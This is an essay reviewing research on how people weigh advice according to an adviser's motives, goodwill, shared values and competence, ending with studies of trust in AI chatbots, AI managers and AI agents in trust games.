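Migrow and colleagues conclude that, if consulting is easy enough, the leader should prefer the better-informed adviser as long as he remains truthful, and add the adviser whose aims are closer to hers only if this doesn't make the first one less honest. Once the better-informed adviser is too biased to stay truthful, she should drop him and turn to the closer one. On this account, closeness makes little difference until the better-informed adviser's aims differ so much from the leader's that she can't believe him, and then it determines whom she should consult. An adviser therefore doesn't deserve steadily more weight the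 closer his aims are to hers.

The priority can change when the adviser also makes the decision. In *The Choice of Political Advisors*, an earlier version of the paper, Park and Squintani (2024) find that a leader should hand over the decision only to the closer adviser, if at all, because she can correct for bias in his advice but not in his decisions. This result assumes that she knows both advisers' biases. If she is unsure of the expert's bias, she may do better to delegate to him.

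### How people judge an adviser's motives

These models take the adviser's aims as known, or at least assign them a probability, but in practice people have to infer them. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. They compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay some attention to where everyone is going. On this view, vigilance is compatible with trust unless the trust is blind.

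Sperber and colleagues think that the main danger in believing what people tell us lies in their interests, because others are wrong no more often than we are. A speaker wants to affect the listener, and either a true or a false statement may do that. Sperber (2013) argues in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant*, a reply to his critic Kourken Michaelian, that people are honest largely because listeners check what they say. If that is right, a patient who stops checking an adviser's claims because the adviser seems to care may weaken one of the adviser's reasons to be accurate.

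Checking motives takes effort, and people often rely on general impressions instead. Sperber and colleagues describe a study in which participants judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit. This shows that people form impressions quickly, but not that the impressions are accurate. Research on lie detection suggests that even trained people find it hard to spot lies from a speaker's behaviour. Wu and colleagues note that manipulators can also exploit the search for goodwill by building a relationship first.

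Bayesian models describe how a careful listener would draw these inferences. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models a learner who hears an answer and infers together what the right answer is, whether the speaker knows it, and whether the speaker is trying to help. If the speaker gives a wrong answer to a question whose answer the learner already knows, the speaker might be ignorant or deceptive. Further answers, or a warning from someone else, help the learner tell which.

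Shafto and colleagues tested the model on earlier experiments with children, including one from *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009). A puppet looked under two cups, one of which hid a sweet, and pointed to one. Four-year-olds always followed it at first. When the experimenter warned them that the puppet always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds went on trusting the puppet. Shafto and colleagues reproduced this difference in the model by assuming that the younger children started with a stronger belief that people are helpful (0.9 instead of 0.6), but they accept that three-year-olds may simply not have understood the word "liar".

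After the warning, a child could still use the puppet's advice by choosing the other cup. If there are only two cups and the child is 90% sure that an informed puppet is lying, the child should be 90% sure the sweet is in the other one. Advice from a puppet that didn't care enough to look wouldn't have helped the child find it, so with only two options, a predictable enemy can be more useful than someone indifferent. But Shafto's model covers only speakers who try to help or hinder, so it can't be used to work out how listeners should treat an informed adviser who doesn't mind either way.

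Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths, in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, treat goodwill as a matter of degree. In their model, a speaker chooses what to recommend according to

λ × the listener's gain + (1 − λ) × the speaker's gain

where λ, the speaker's benevolence, runs from 0 (wholly selfish) to 1 (wholly altruistic). Suppose that a good credit card is worth 1 to the listener and a bad one 0, while a referral bonus is worth 1 to the speaker. A friend with a λ of 0.9 values recommending a good card without a bonus at 0.9, and a bad card with a bonus at 0.1. For a stranger with a λ of 0.2, the figures are 0.2 and 0.8. The bonus is enough to explain the stranger's recommendation, so it tells the listener little about the card.

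Without a bonus, the speaker has only λ times the listener's gain to consider, so a speaker with λ near 0 has almost no preference between the cards and may recommend either. The model therefore implies that advice from someone who neither cares about the listener nor has a stake in the choice is noisy but not slanted. In the weighting formula, A is larger and B is 0.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two tests of this model. In the first, 626 Americans imagined a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner who would receive a bonus of $0 to $1,000 for recommending a credit card. Other scenarios concerned houses and medical treatment. People thought better of the recommended option when the adviser was closer to them and worse of it when the bonus was larger, but the bonus mattered less when they thought the adviser was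 benevolent. Their average answers correlated with the model's predictions at 0.94 or higher in each scenario. But simply subtracting the adviser's incentive from their benevolence predicted the answers about as well.

The second experiment, with 555 people, distinguished between the Bayesian model and the subtraction rule by pairing the adviser's reward with a benefit to the listener. A referral bonus, for example, was split equally between them. Larger rewards made people more confident in the recommendation, as the Bayesian model predicted and the subtraction rule did not. People seem to consider whether the adviser gains at their expense, and shared interests can reassure them even when the adviser is a stranger.

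These were judgements about imagined advice, and close advisers differ from distant ones in more than how much they care. A romantic partner probably also knows more about someone's spending habits than a stranger does, which would make the partner's advice about credit cards better.

### Caring advisers who lie

Sperber and colleagues write that a reliable informant must be competent and benevolent, but by "benevolent" they mean that the informant intends to share genuine information. An adviser who cares about someone may not be benevolent in this sense, because people also lie to those they care about.

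In *Lying Because We Care*, Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) asked people to give feedback on a badly written essay. Making people feel compassion for the writer led them to inflate their feedback more, partly because they thought it more important to avoid hurting the writer's feelings.

The writer could correct for this if kindness always added the same amount. But suppose a friend adds anything from 0 to 20 points to her honest opinion, with each amount equally likely. The writer can subtract the average of 10 points, but the amount she adds still varies, with a variance of about 33. With J and A at 100, the right weight for the friend's advice is 0.43, compared with 0.50 for an equally able stranger who doesn't soften the verdict.

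Telling a lie that benefits someone else can increase one kind of trust in the liar and reduce another. *Prosocial Lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) found that people passed more money to someone who had told such a lie when they were playing a trust game that depended on that person's generosity. But when the game depended on whether the person's statements were true, such lies reduced trust. People taking advice need the second kind of trust, so an experiment that measures only how benevolent an adviser seems may give a high score to someone whose statements they have reason to doubt.

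The reaction also depends on whether the lie clearly helps. Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg (2018), in *Paternalistic Lies*, found that people appreciated lies with unmistakable benefits but resented those that required the liar to guess what was good for them. They saw such lies as violating their autonomy, thought the liar had misjudged what they wanted, and doubted that the liar meant well. A surgeon who hides a risk to spare the patient worry is guessing that not knowing is better for the patient.

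A kind surgeon can mislead a patient without saying anything false. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The surgeon might leave out bad results in the same way, for the patient's sake. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites research suggesting that listeners fail to guard against speakers who exploit how they will be interpreted. The patient should therefore give more weight to an adviser's care if she also has evidence that he tells people things they don't want to hear.

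### Advice about what is good for someone

So far the advice has concerned a fact, such as how long a knee takes to heal. Whether to have the operation also depends on what matters to the patient.

Suppose a patient and her surgeon agree on all the facts about her knee. Out of 10, operating now scores 8 for pain relief and 3 for safety, while waiting scores 5 and 7. She bases 70% of her decision on pain relief and 30% on safety, so operating now scores 6.5 overall and waiting scores 5.6. The surgeon gives pain relief 40% and safety 60%, so he scores operating now at 5.0 and waiting at 6.2, and tells her to wait. His advice is wrong by her standards, even though he knows everything relevant about knees.

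On questions like this, an adviser's values are part of his competence. He needs to share the patient's priorities, or at least know them and set his own aside. A difference in values works like slant. If she knows he is more cautious than she is, she can allow for it, but if she doesn't know what he values, her uncertainty adds to B. Care may help by making him ask what she wants. But if he assumes she wants what he would want, his care doesn't help, and an indifferent surgeon who routinely asks patients about their priorities may give her better advice.

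This reasoning assumes that what is good for her depends on her own priorities. Some philosophers would deny this, and most people can think of someone whose priorities were bad for them. If what is good for her is partly independent of what she now wants, an adviser who disagrees with her may understand it better than one who agrees. But she has to judge an adviser's values by her own, so she will tend to think like-minded advisers are wise whether or not they are.

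Like-minded advisers also tend to make similar mistakes. The formula assumed that the patient's errors and her adviser's were independent. If J and A are both 100 but the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the two answers reduces her average squared error to 75 instead of 50. A friend who shares her outlook and reads the same websites may be the best person to help her decide how much pain she would put up with to avoid a risk, but an equally knowledgeable stranger would be better at helping her estimate the size of that risk.

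## Experiments with human advisers: goodwill, shared values and competence

Several experiments with human advisers come close to keeping the advice the same and changing only what people believe about the adviser's motives. But most compare a well-meaning adviser with one who might lie, has shown distrust or is unkind, so people may give the well-meaning adviser's advice more weight only because they are wary of the other adviser.

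### Identical advice from helpful and suspect advisers

In Jaquiery's date-estimation experiment, the adviser who supposedly might mislead people was as accurate as the helpful one. Participants placed a marker 11 years wide on a timeline to show when an event happened. The advice was another marker of the same width, and about two-thirds of the time its centre fell within 11 years of the correct date. Each participant answered six questions with each adviser, rating each piece of advice as honest, possibly deceptive or deceptive before giving a final answer. They got no feedback on these questions, so they could not discover that the two advisers were equally accurate.

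Jaquiery recruited 20 people for this experiment and analysed data from 17. Participants gave more weight to the helpful adviser's advice when they thought it honest, and they rated advice as honest 1.8 times as often when it came from that adviser.

A second experiment replaced the two advisers with two groups, and participants met a new adviser on every question. Jaquiery recruited 71 people and analysed data from 46 of them. Participants read that everyone in one group would try their best to help, and that some members of the other might sometimes try to mislead. The table gives the mean weights from both experiments. The first three rows cover only the people who used all three ratings.

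| Advice | Same two advisers throughout | New adviser each time |
|---|---|---|
| Rated deceptive | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Rated possibly deceptive | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Rated honest | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Rated honest, from a helpful source | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Rated honest, from a suspect source | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Much of the effect of suspicion came from people rejecting more of the advice. Jaquiery suggests that this was the main effect with the suspect group, and that people treated advice fairly normally once they had accepted it. With a single suspect adviser, they seemed to remain hesitant even about advice they thought was honest. In Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model, a suspect group would affect whether people decline the advice, and a suspect individual would also affect how far they move toward it. But the evidence for this contrast is weak, because it depends on a gap of 0.19 in one small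 experiment and 0.11 in another, and chance could easily explain why one is larger.

Participants would have done better to trust both advisers more. In the first experiment, their own first answers were wrong by 19 years on average, and the advice by only 8. The weighting formula gives a best weight of about 0.85 for advice that much better, so people gave too little weight even to the helpful adviser's advice. The warning about the other adviser was false, so acting on it meant ignoring good information. Advice from the helpful adviser reduced participants' errors by 9.7 years and advice from the suspect one by 6.2, although this difference could be due to chance.

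The description mattered most when the advice was surprising, as the calculations about insincere advice would predict. When people thought the helpful adviser's advice was honest, every extra 10 years between the advice and their own answer moved their final answer about 9 years further. They apparently took a large disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. With the suspect adviser, they were more likely to take it as a sign of deception and keep their own answer. Jaquiery did not plan this analysis in advance, and it rests on only about 200 answers. But people in the second experiment were also more likely to call advice deceptive when it was far from their own answer, and this tendency seemed stronger when the advice came from the suspect group.

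The figures of 0.67 and 0.48 are also hard to compare, because the advice they are based on probably differed in how far it was from people's own answers. People more readily accepted distant advice as honest when it came from the helpful adviser.

These experiments are small. Two of the 17 people in the first never rated the suspect adviser's advice as honest, so the comparison excludes the two who may have been most suspicious. Jaquiery also stopped collecting data once the evidence passed a threshold set in advance, which tends to exaggerate an effect. The threshold was a Bayes factor of 3, meaning the results were three times as likely if people weighted the advisers' advice differently as if they didn't. The first experiment ended at 3.38 and the second at 2.91, just below the threshold. The first did, however, replicate an earlier result.

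Some participants may have discounted the advice because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Jaquiery had first tried to create the difference between advisers more subtly, by assigning participants and advisers to arbitrary groups so that some advisers would seem to be on the participant's side. Questionnaires showed that this did not change how people saw the advisers, so Jaquiery told participants outright which ones might mislead them. People notice an explicit warning, but it comes close to an instruction to discount the advice.

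### When honest advice is also better advice

Jaquiery's participants had only a description to judge by. In *Neural representations of honesty predict future trust behavior* (Bellucci, Molter and Park, 2019), 31 people learned from experience which advisers were honest. Participants chose one of two hidden cards and won €1 if it was the higher or lost €1 if it was the lower. An adviser who had seen one of the cards said what number was on it. After choosing, participants saw both cards and learned whether the adviser had told the truth.

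People followed the honest advisers more often than the dishonest ones, by 3 to 10 percentage points. At first they followed both about equally. Over time they followed the dishonest advisers less, while their use of the honest ones' advice showed no clear change. At least in this game, then, the gap arose because people gave dishonest advisers less weight than they had at the start, rather than giving honest advisers more.

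Bellucci and colleagues conclude that participants responded to the advisers' character rather than to their own winnings, because having just won or lost made no detectable difference to whether they took the next piece of advice. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of an adviser's motives from the effect of the advice's quality, because an honest report in this game is also an accurate one. Participants won 63.5% of rounds with honest advisers and 56.7% with dishonest ones, so a player with no interest in anyone's character would still have had reason to prefer the honest advisers. The experiment also concerns honesty rather than care, since an adviser can report a card truthfully without caring whether the player wins.

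### A caring adviser and one who is "not particularly caring"

Of these experiments, *Updating beliefs about pain following advice* (Krahé, Koukoutsakis and Fotopoulou, 2024) comes closest to comparing care with indifference. The researchers asked women to hold one hand in nearly freezing water for as long as they could bear it, up to three minutes. Each woman wrote down how long she expected to last with the other hand, then heard an estimate from "Alice", whom she believed to be a medical student learning to judge other people's pain. Alice was in fact working for the researchers, and her estimate was always 35%, 50% or 65% higher than the woman's own.

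Before they met Alice, the women read comments about her that supposedly came from earlier participants. For one group, the comments described her as caring and attentive. For the other, they included remarks such as "I didn't find Alice particularly caring", but nobody suggested that she would lie.

Women who had read the favourable comments gave Alice's estimate a weight of 0.51, and the others gave it about a third. If a woman expected to last 60 seconds and Alice said 90, she would revise her estimate to about 75 seconds if she had read the favourable comments and about 70 if she had not.

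The comments described more than Alice's concern. One favourable comment called her keen to estimate pain "correctly and safely", and one unfavourable comment said she didn't seem very interested in getting better at it. Krahé and colleagues had removed comments about her ability after a pilot study, but they kept those about effort and safety. A woman who read the unfavourable comments therefore had reason to expect a less accurate estimate, whatever she thought about Alice's attitude to her. The lower weight may reflect this expectation.

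The statistical evidence is also weaker than the averages suggest. In the main analysis of 63 women, the comments had a significant effect after adjustment for age and hand temperature. In a simpler analysis of how much the women changed their expectations, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.13).

Women who took more of Alice's advice kept their hand in the water for longer. Perhaps her optimism helped them to endure it, which would make her advice partly self-fulfilling. Or perhaps the women who felt able to last longer were also readier to believe her. The comments had no detectable direct effect on how long the women lasted, so if they helped at all, they did so by making women accept the estimate. A doctor gives similar advice when she tells a patient that he can manage the first week after an operation, and whether he believes her may matter as much as whether she is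 right.

### Advisers who share the advice-taker's values

An adviser may share someone's values without caring about that person. In *Trust in motives, trust in competence*, Twyman, Harvey and Harries (2008) varied shared values and past accuracy separately to test a model of how people respond to information about risk. In this model, people's trust in an adviser's motives depends on how similar the adviser's values seem to their own, and their trust in the adviser's competence depends on how good the earlier advice was.

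Twyman and colleagues asked 152 students in London to estimate the yearly risk of death from activities such as scuba diving, mining and riding a motorbike. For each activity, students saw one estimate from a government agency and one from a consumer organisation. A computer generated both estimates so that one source was typically wrong by about 5% and the other by about 20%. For the first 16 activities, students learned the true figure after answering, so they could work out which source was more accurate. For the next 16 they had no feedback, and the researchers used these answers to measure trust.

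Before they began, the students had agreed or disagreed with five statements, including "money matters more than most things" and "being sociable is a good thing". A photograph and a short text introduced a representative of each source. One representative had given the same answers as the student to all five statements, and the other had given the opposite answers. For half of the students, the representative who shared their values came from the more accurate source.

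Since the students gave no first answer, Twyman and colleagues could not calculate the weight of advice. They measured how much closer each answer was to the better source's estimate:

relative trust = distance from the worse advice / (distance from the worse advice + distance from the better advice)

If the better source estimates 12 deaths per million, the worse one estimates 20 and the student answers 15, the answer is 3 away from the better estimate and 5 away from the worse one, so relative trust is 5/8, or 0.63. A value of 0.5 means the student treated the two sources equally. As long as the answer lies between the two estimates, relative trust is the share of the weight given to the better source. The researchers calculated stated trust similarly, by dividing the student's trust rating for the better source by the sum of the ratings for both.

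Students relied more on the better source, with relative trust of 0.61 when this was the government agency and 0.58 when it was the consumer organisation. Stated trust was lower, at 0.57 and 0.55, so the students distinguished between good and bad advice more sharply in their answers than in their ratings. But they still gave the better source far too little weight, since the weighting formula gives it a share of 0.94 when the other source's typical error is four times as large.

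Shared values had a separate effect: relative trust in the better source was higher when that source shared the student's values and lower when the worse source did. The effect was modest, and the published test statistic implies that it accounted for about 6% of the variation between students that the other factors left unexplained. Having a representative of the same sex and age group as the student had a somewhat smaller effect. Neither kind of similarity is much of a guide to how much a source knows about deaths from scuba diving. Leaning towards a like-minded source made students more or less accurate depending on whether it happened to be the better one.

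Twyman and colleagues found no interaction between accuracy and shared values, and concluded that the two influence trust independently. But their measure can't show whether shared values matter more when the source is accurate, because every student compared a like-minded source with one that held opposite values, and the measure records only the balance between the two sources. The analysis did show that shared values had a similar effect for the government agency and the consumer organisation, and on what students said and what they did.

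The students may also have thought that like-minded sources were more accurate. Twyman and colleagues asked them to rate each source's accuracy and bias, but did not report the answers. The other source disagreed with the student about everything, so part of the effect may come from students giving less weight to a source that disagreed with them. An adviser whose values the students didn't know would have made a better baseline.

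Questionnaire answers can make shared values look more important than they were in Twyman's experiment. In two earlier surveys about a nuclear waste agency, trust in the agency correlated at 0.66 and 0.68 with how far people thought it shared their values. The same questionnaire gave correlations of only 0.25 and 0.30 in the experiment, perhaps partly because the experiment covered a much wider range of hazards.

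### Advisers who show trust

The largest set of experiments concerns an adviser's trust in the person receiving the advice. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) reports five studies with 1,599 participants in total. Four of the studies began with a money game in which the future adviser had 10 points and could give the recipient either all of them or just one. The researchers tripled the points given, and the recipient would later decide how many to return. Giving all 10 points rather than one meant trusting the recipient to return a fair share.

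In the three studies that used only this pairing, the recipient then answered questions with advice from the same person. In the first study, participants saw a grid of coloured cells for one second and judged which of two colours was more common. Their adviser had seen the grid for eight seconds. When the two disagreed, participants switched to a trusting adviser's answer 62.5% of the time and to a distrustful adviser's answer 37.6% of the time.

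There was little reason for this difference. The advisers had made their choice in the money game without knowing anything about the recipient, so the choice didn't show good judgement about people. They also earned money for accurate advice and gained nothing from having it followed, as the participants knew, so a selfish adviser had as much reason to be accurate as a generous one.

In their next experiments, Haran and Weisel asked participants to estimate the average of 100 numbers after seeing a few of them, which let the researchers calculate how much weight the advice deserved. In one experiment, participants saw 10 of the numbers and the adviser had seen either 20 or 5. If the two samples are independent, the weighting formula gives weights of 0.67 for the better-informed adviser and 0.33 for the worse-informed one. Haran and Weisel allowed for possible overlap between the samples and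 arrived at 0.72 and 0.31.

The 404 people in this experiment gave more weight to a trusting adviser, whether the adviser was well or poorly informed. This helped them when the adviser was well informed, because people normally give good advice too little weight. When the adviser was poorly informed, they gave the advice significantly more weight than it deserved. People with a distrustful adviser heavily underused well-informed advice but gave poorly informed advice about the right weight. A sign of goodwill therefore increased the weight people gave to advice in general, but did not help them tell good advice from bad.

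One possible explanation is that being trusted puts people in a better mood and makes them more open to anybody's opinion. Haran and Weisel tested this with 609 people. When people received advice from the person who had trusted or distrusted them, the gap between trusting and distrustful advisers was 0.76 standard deviations. When they had only watched their adviser trust or distrust somebody else, the gap was 0.43. When they had played the money game with one partner and then received advice from another, it was 0.19, small enough to be due to chance. The effect therefore depended mainly on how the adviser had behaved, even when people had gained nothing by it.

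Across three of the experiments, people also believed that a trusting adviser had been accurate in about one more round out of eight than a distrustful one, although the advice was equally good. This belief accounted for part of the extra weight they gave to trusting advisers, but the adviser's trust still had an effect among people who gave their advisers the same accuracy score. Participants gave these scores after taking the advice, so some may have been justifying what they had already done.

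Gratitude might explain the rest, if people follow advice to return a favour. In that case, those who handed back more points at the end should also have followed more of the advice. In the first experiment, the two were weakly correlated among people whose advisers had trusted them, but the next experiment found no such correlation. Most of the trusted people in the first experiment returned exactly half, so the number of points may be a poor measure of how grateful they felt.

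The last study measured perceived care directly. In it, 202 employed people in Israel imagined that Jonathan, a senior colleague, had either trusted them to lead an important presentation or passed them over. They rated his competence, integrity and benevolence. The benevolence items included statements such as "Jonathan is very concerned about my welfare". After reading that he had recommended one of two job candidates, they said how likely they were to follow his advice.

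People whom Jonathan had trusted rated him higher on all three qualities and were more likely to follow his advice. When Haran and Weisel examined the separate contributions of these ratings and of people's wish to repay him, only perceived competence clearly helped to explain the effect. But perceived benevolence and integrity and the wish to repay him rose and fell together, so their separate contributions were hard to distinguish. A measure combining the three also helped to explain the effect, alongside competence, but in a repetition with 133 students its contribution fell just short of statistical significance. The results leave open whether perceived care adds anything once people have formed a view of an adviser's competence.

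Trust had a similar effect on imagined and real choices, even though people don't always know how they would act. The effect was 0.63 standard deviations in the hypothetical study, and between 0.59 and 0.76 when participants had money at stake and received advice from the person who had trusted or distrusted them. A different weakness of imagined cases is that they let in extra information. For example, if Jonathan passes over someone who knows she is good at presentations, she could reasonably conclude that he is a poor judge of people and give his opinion of a job candidate less weight.

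All these studies compare trust with distrust, and Haran and Weisel treat the two as distant points on one scale. Someone who keeps nine points out of ten may be cautious, selfish or indifferent, and the recipient can't tell which. In the first three experiments, everyone's adviser had been either trusting or distrustful, so the results can't show whether people gave extra weight to advice from trusting advisers or discounted advice from distrustful ones.

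### When the kinder adviser knows less

So far the caring adviser has usually been as competent as the alternative, but the patient may have to choose between a kind surgeon with ordinary skills and an excellent one who doesn't seem to care about her.

White (2005) varied an adviser's benevolence and expertise separately. According to Haran and Weisel's summary, benevolence increased people's use of advice when a decision was emotionally difficult, and people valued expertise when it was less so. If this holds for the patient, she would look for concern when she asks whether to risk an operation, and for skill when she asks how long a knee takes to heal.

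That could be a mistake, because the risks of an operation don't depend on how frightening it is to think about. But an adviser's discretion and values also tend to matter more in hard decisions. And people want more from advice than accuracy. Haran and Weisel list emotional support, a second perspective and someone to share the responsibility. If the patient wants to feel less alone with her decision, a caring adviser whose advice is slightly worse still gives her something that a more skilful one may not.

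Developmental psychologists have tested kindness against competence more directly, in experiments with young children. Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013), in *When do children trust the expert?*, introduced preschoolers to two men, one an expert on eagles and the other on bicycles, who gave different names for the same unfamiliar object. Some objects belonged to one man's subject and some to the other's. Jarrett (2013), in *Young children trust kindness over expertise*, describes the experiments in more detail. In the first experiment, 48 children aged three to five had to decide whom to believe without being told anything about the men's kindness. The three-year-olds struggled to favour the relevant expert, and the older children favoured him only modestly.

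In the second experiment, one man showed through his face, posture and tone of voice that he was nice, and the other that he was nasty. The children believed the nice man 70% of the time. They favoured the relevant expert only when he was also the nice one. In the third, one man was an expert and the children were told that the other was not. They still believed the nice man 62% of the time, and this rose to only 65% when he was the expert.

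Guessing would give 50%, so 62% is a moderate preference for the nice non-expert. The alternative was again worse than an indifferent adviser, because a nasty expert might well give a child the wrong name on purpose. Nobody tested an expert who was neither nice nor nasty. The children also saw only that the man was warm, and had no other evidence about whether he cared about them. Landrum and colleagues found that children credited the nice non-expert with knowledge as well, which suggests that they followed him partly because they thought he knew the answer.

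The children's weak use of expertise may explain those earlier results as much as their liking for kindness does. Angie Johnston, who also worked on those experiments, later led a study of 187 children aged three to five, which the Yale Daily News reported. The children chose whether to believe a competent but mean person or a nice but incompetent one. When they had to work out each person's competence from past behaviour, they believed the two equally often. When the experimenters told them who was competent, they believed the competent one. Whom a child believed was related to how well they could judge competence, but not to how well they could judge kindness.

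So kindness may determine whose advice people trust mainly when they can't tell who is competent. Adults are better than preschoolers at judging whether someone knows the names of birds, but a patient may be no better at judging a surgeon's technique. She will find it much easier to tell whether he listened to her. This is only an analogy, since adults may realise what they can't judge and look for other evidence, such as the surgeon's results.

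Few of these experiments include adults. In one that did, 81 children aged three to six and 26 adults chose between people with opposite traits, such as an honest person and a dishonest one. Both groups preferred to ask and to believe people who were nice, smart and honest. Children under five also tended to think that such people knew things they'd had no chance to find out. The adults were choosing between nice and mean people, so their preference for nice ones is unsurprising and doesn't show that they would choose niceness over knowledge.

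Kindness may also count for less when the kind person has bad news. Croce and Boseovski (2020), in *Trait or testimony?*, told 123 children aged four to eight about a painting they couldn't see. A nice person said it was bad and a mean person said it was good. The children tended to believe the mean person, and the tendency grew stronger with age. They also preferred to ask the mean person about another painting. But when asked whom they would rather have as a friend, the children chose the nice one.

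## When an adviser without motives is trusted more, and when less

An AI system is the clearest example of an adviser that many people think has no motives. Suppose the patient with the bad knee asks a chatbot whether to put off her operation, and assumes that it doesn't want anything, for her or for itself. She could treat this as a reason to give its advice more weight or less.

The argument from disinterest has these steps:

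1. The chatbot has no motives.
2. An adviser with no motives has no reason to mislead her.
3. Advice deserves more weight if the adviser has no reason to mislead her.
4. So the chatbot's advice deserves more weight.

The argument from indifference starts from the same premise:

1. The chatbot has no motives.
2. An adviser with no motives has no concern for her.
3. Advice deserves less weight if the adviser has no concern for her.
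4. So the chatbot's advice deserves less weight.

Both arguments can be right because they leave open whose advice the patient is comparing with the chatbot's. By the weighting formula, an unbiased chatbot's advice deserves more weight than that of an equally skilled surgeon whose fee biases him unpredictably, but less than that of an unbiased surgeon who cares enough to study her scans more closely.

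The argument from indifference makes the doubtful assumption that an adviser who doesn't care will give worse advice. This is plausible for a bored surgeon, but a chatbot may be thorough because its developers trained it to be. Its lack of concern would matter more if the person it advises needed it to find out what she values, and even then a well-designed system might ask her.

A chatbot with no motives can still give misleading advice if the company running it wants it to, just as a dishonest butcher can set his scales to read high. This is a gap in the argument from disinterest, which infers from the chatbot's lack of motives that there is no reason for its advice to be misleading. The patient needs to know what the company wants, as well as whether the chatbot has any motives.

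### Offers that seem neither selfish nor kind

People seem to accept the premise that the two arguments share. In *Bad News?*, Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) found that when an offer was worse than expected, consumers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if it came from an AI system rather than a human. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more favourably to a human.

In one comparison, a ride to a restaurant cost $15 and the ride back cost several times as much. People tolerated the high price better when a chatbot offered it, Garvey explained in WXYZ's *Chatbots better than humans for delivering bad news, study finds*.

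Garvey and colleagues attribute both results to the intentions people infer. A person who raises the price seems selfish, and a person who lowers it seems kind. An AI seems neither, so people resent its bad offers less and are less grateful for its good ones. People responded better to a service robot's good offers when it had a human shape and face, apparently because they thought it had stronger intentions.

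The result for good offers may be more dependable. A study led by marketing researcher Gizem Yalcin Williams found that people were happier to hear good news from a human than from an AI, but felt the same about bad news from either, according to Digital Journal's *How does AI make us feel about ourselves?*. If so, an AI's lack of kindness consistently makes good news less welcome, but its lack of selfishness doesn't always make bad news easier to accept.

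Garvey's results come from offers rather than advice, so they show what people believe about an AI's motives but not how much weight they would give to its advice. A passenger can see what a ride costs, and the price is the same whatever the seller intended. But a patient usually can't see how good a recommendation is, so she may use the adviser's intentions to estimate its quality.

The same beliefs could still affect how much weight people give to advice. A patient might be less suspicious of a chatbot that recommended an expensive operation than of a surgeon who did. But if the chatbot told her to wait, she would have less reason to be impressed than if a surgeon gave up a fee by giving the same advice.

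### Managers who don't seem to care

Research on AI managers gives more support to the argument from indifference. Li and Bitterly (2024), in *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Artificial Intelligence Management*, surveyed 400 delivery riders in China and ran three experiments, with 2,350 participants in total. They found that people saw AI management as less benevolent than human management.

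The survey alone can't show that this was a matter of perception, because the riders with human managers really were treated better. As Li and Bitterly explain in *AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?* (2025), an algorithm assigned orders to half of the riders, fined them for delays and could dismiss them without human involvement. The other half used the same system but also had human managers, who corrected unfair assignments and helped them challenge penalties. But in one of the experiments, 400 American employees imagined working for either an AI or a human manager with the same pay and monitoring, and they still trusted the AI less.

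A further comparison separated the kind of manager from the kind of treatment. In a poster on the research, *How Perceived Lack of Benevolence Harms Trust of Algorithmic Management* (2022), Li and Bitterly report these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Workplace and manager | Benevolence | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive, human | 5.38 | 4.50 |
| Supportive, AI | 3.84 | 3.34 |
| Abusive, human | 1.89 | 1.85 |
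| Abusive, AI | 2.05 | 1.89 |

People gave the AI manager less credit than the human one for good treatment, as in Garvey's experiments. But the AI got no noticeable benefit from lacking malice, since people distrusted abusive human and AI managers about equally. Both ratings were near the bottom of the scale, which left little room for a difference. People may also excuse one high price from an AI more easily than repeated mistreatment.

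Li and Bitterly found that perceived benevolence helped to explain the lower trust in AI managers, even after they adjusted for how able and principled the managers seemed. Most experiments on human advisers establish less, because participants often think that a caring adviser is also more competent. But Li and Bitterly's result depends on a statistical adjustment, and they measured ratings of trust in a manager, not the weight people give to advice.

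The gap depended on what workers needed. They strongly preferred a human manager in crises, or when they were distressed or felt they were losing control, even if the human sent exactly the same message as the AI. For routine deliveries and ordinary requests for time off, an AI could earn similar trust by being reliable and competent. Li and Bitterly saw something similar when they tried AI grading on their own students, who wanted whoever read their essays to care about them, even if an AI might grade more accurately.

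Managers have more power over people than advisers do, and often more discretion. A rider can't ignore a fine the way a patient can ignore a recommendation. Concern may therefore matter more in a manager than in an adviser whose claims people can check and reject.

### An AI with aims of its own

If people trust AI because they think it has no selfish aims, they should trust it less when they learn it has some. Samson and Zaleskiewicz (2026), in *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, tested how people respond to humans and AI agents with stated aims. They had 400 Americans play a trust game like Haran and Weisel's, except that people could send the other player any number of their 10 tokens, each worth a penny.

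Participants read that the other player was either a human or an AI agent. In the "high warmth" version, the player was a "partner" who "wants what's best for you". In the "low warmth" version, the player was an "opponent" who "wants what's best for them". Participants also read that the player's skill at the game was either 1 or 10 out of 10.

| Other player | Sent to a partner who wants what's best for you | Sent to a self-interested opponent |
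|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.31 tokens | 4.85 tokens |
| AI agent | 6.32 tokens | 3.47 tokens |

People trusted an apparently well-meaning AI as much as a well-meaning human, but trusted a selfish AI less than a selfish human. Descriptions of warmth affected what people sent more than descriptions of skill did, although Samson and Zaleskiewicz had expected an AI's competence to matter more than its warmth. Of the variation that the other factors didn't explain, warmth accounted for about 10% and skill for about 1%. The evidence that warmth mattered more for AI than for humans is weaker (p = 0.04).

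Samson and Zaleskiewicz suggest that people fear AI systems that pursue their own goals. Participants may also have expected a selfish human to return something out of fairness or embarrassment, but a selfish AI to keep everything. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

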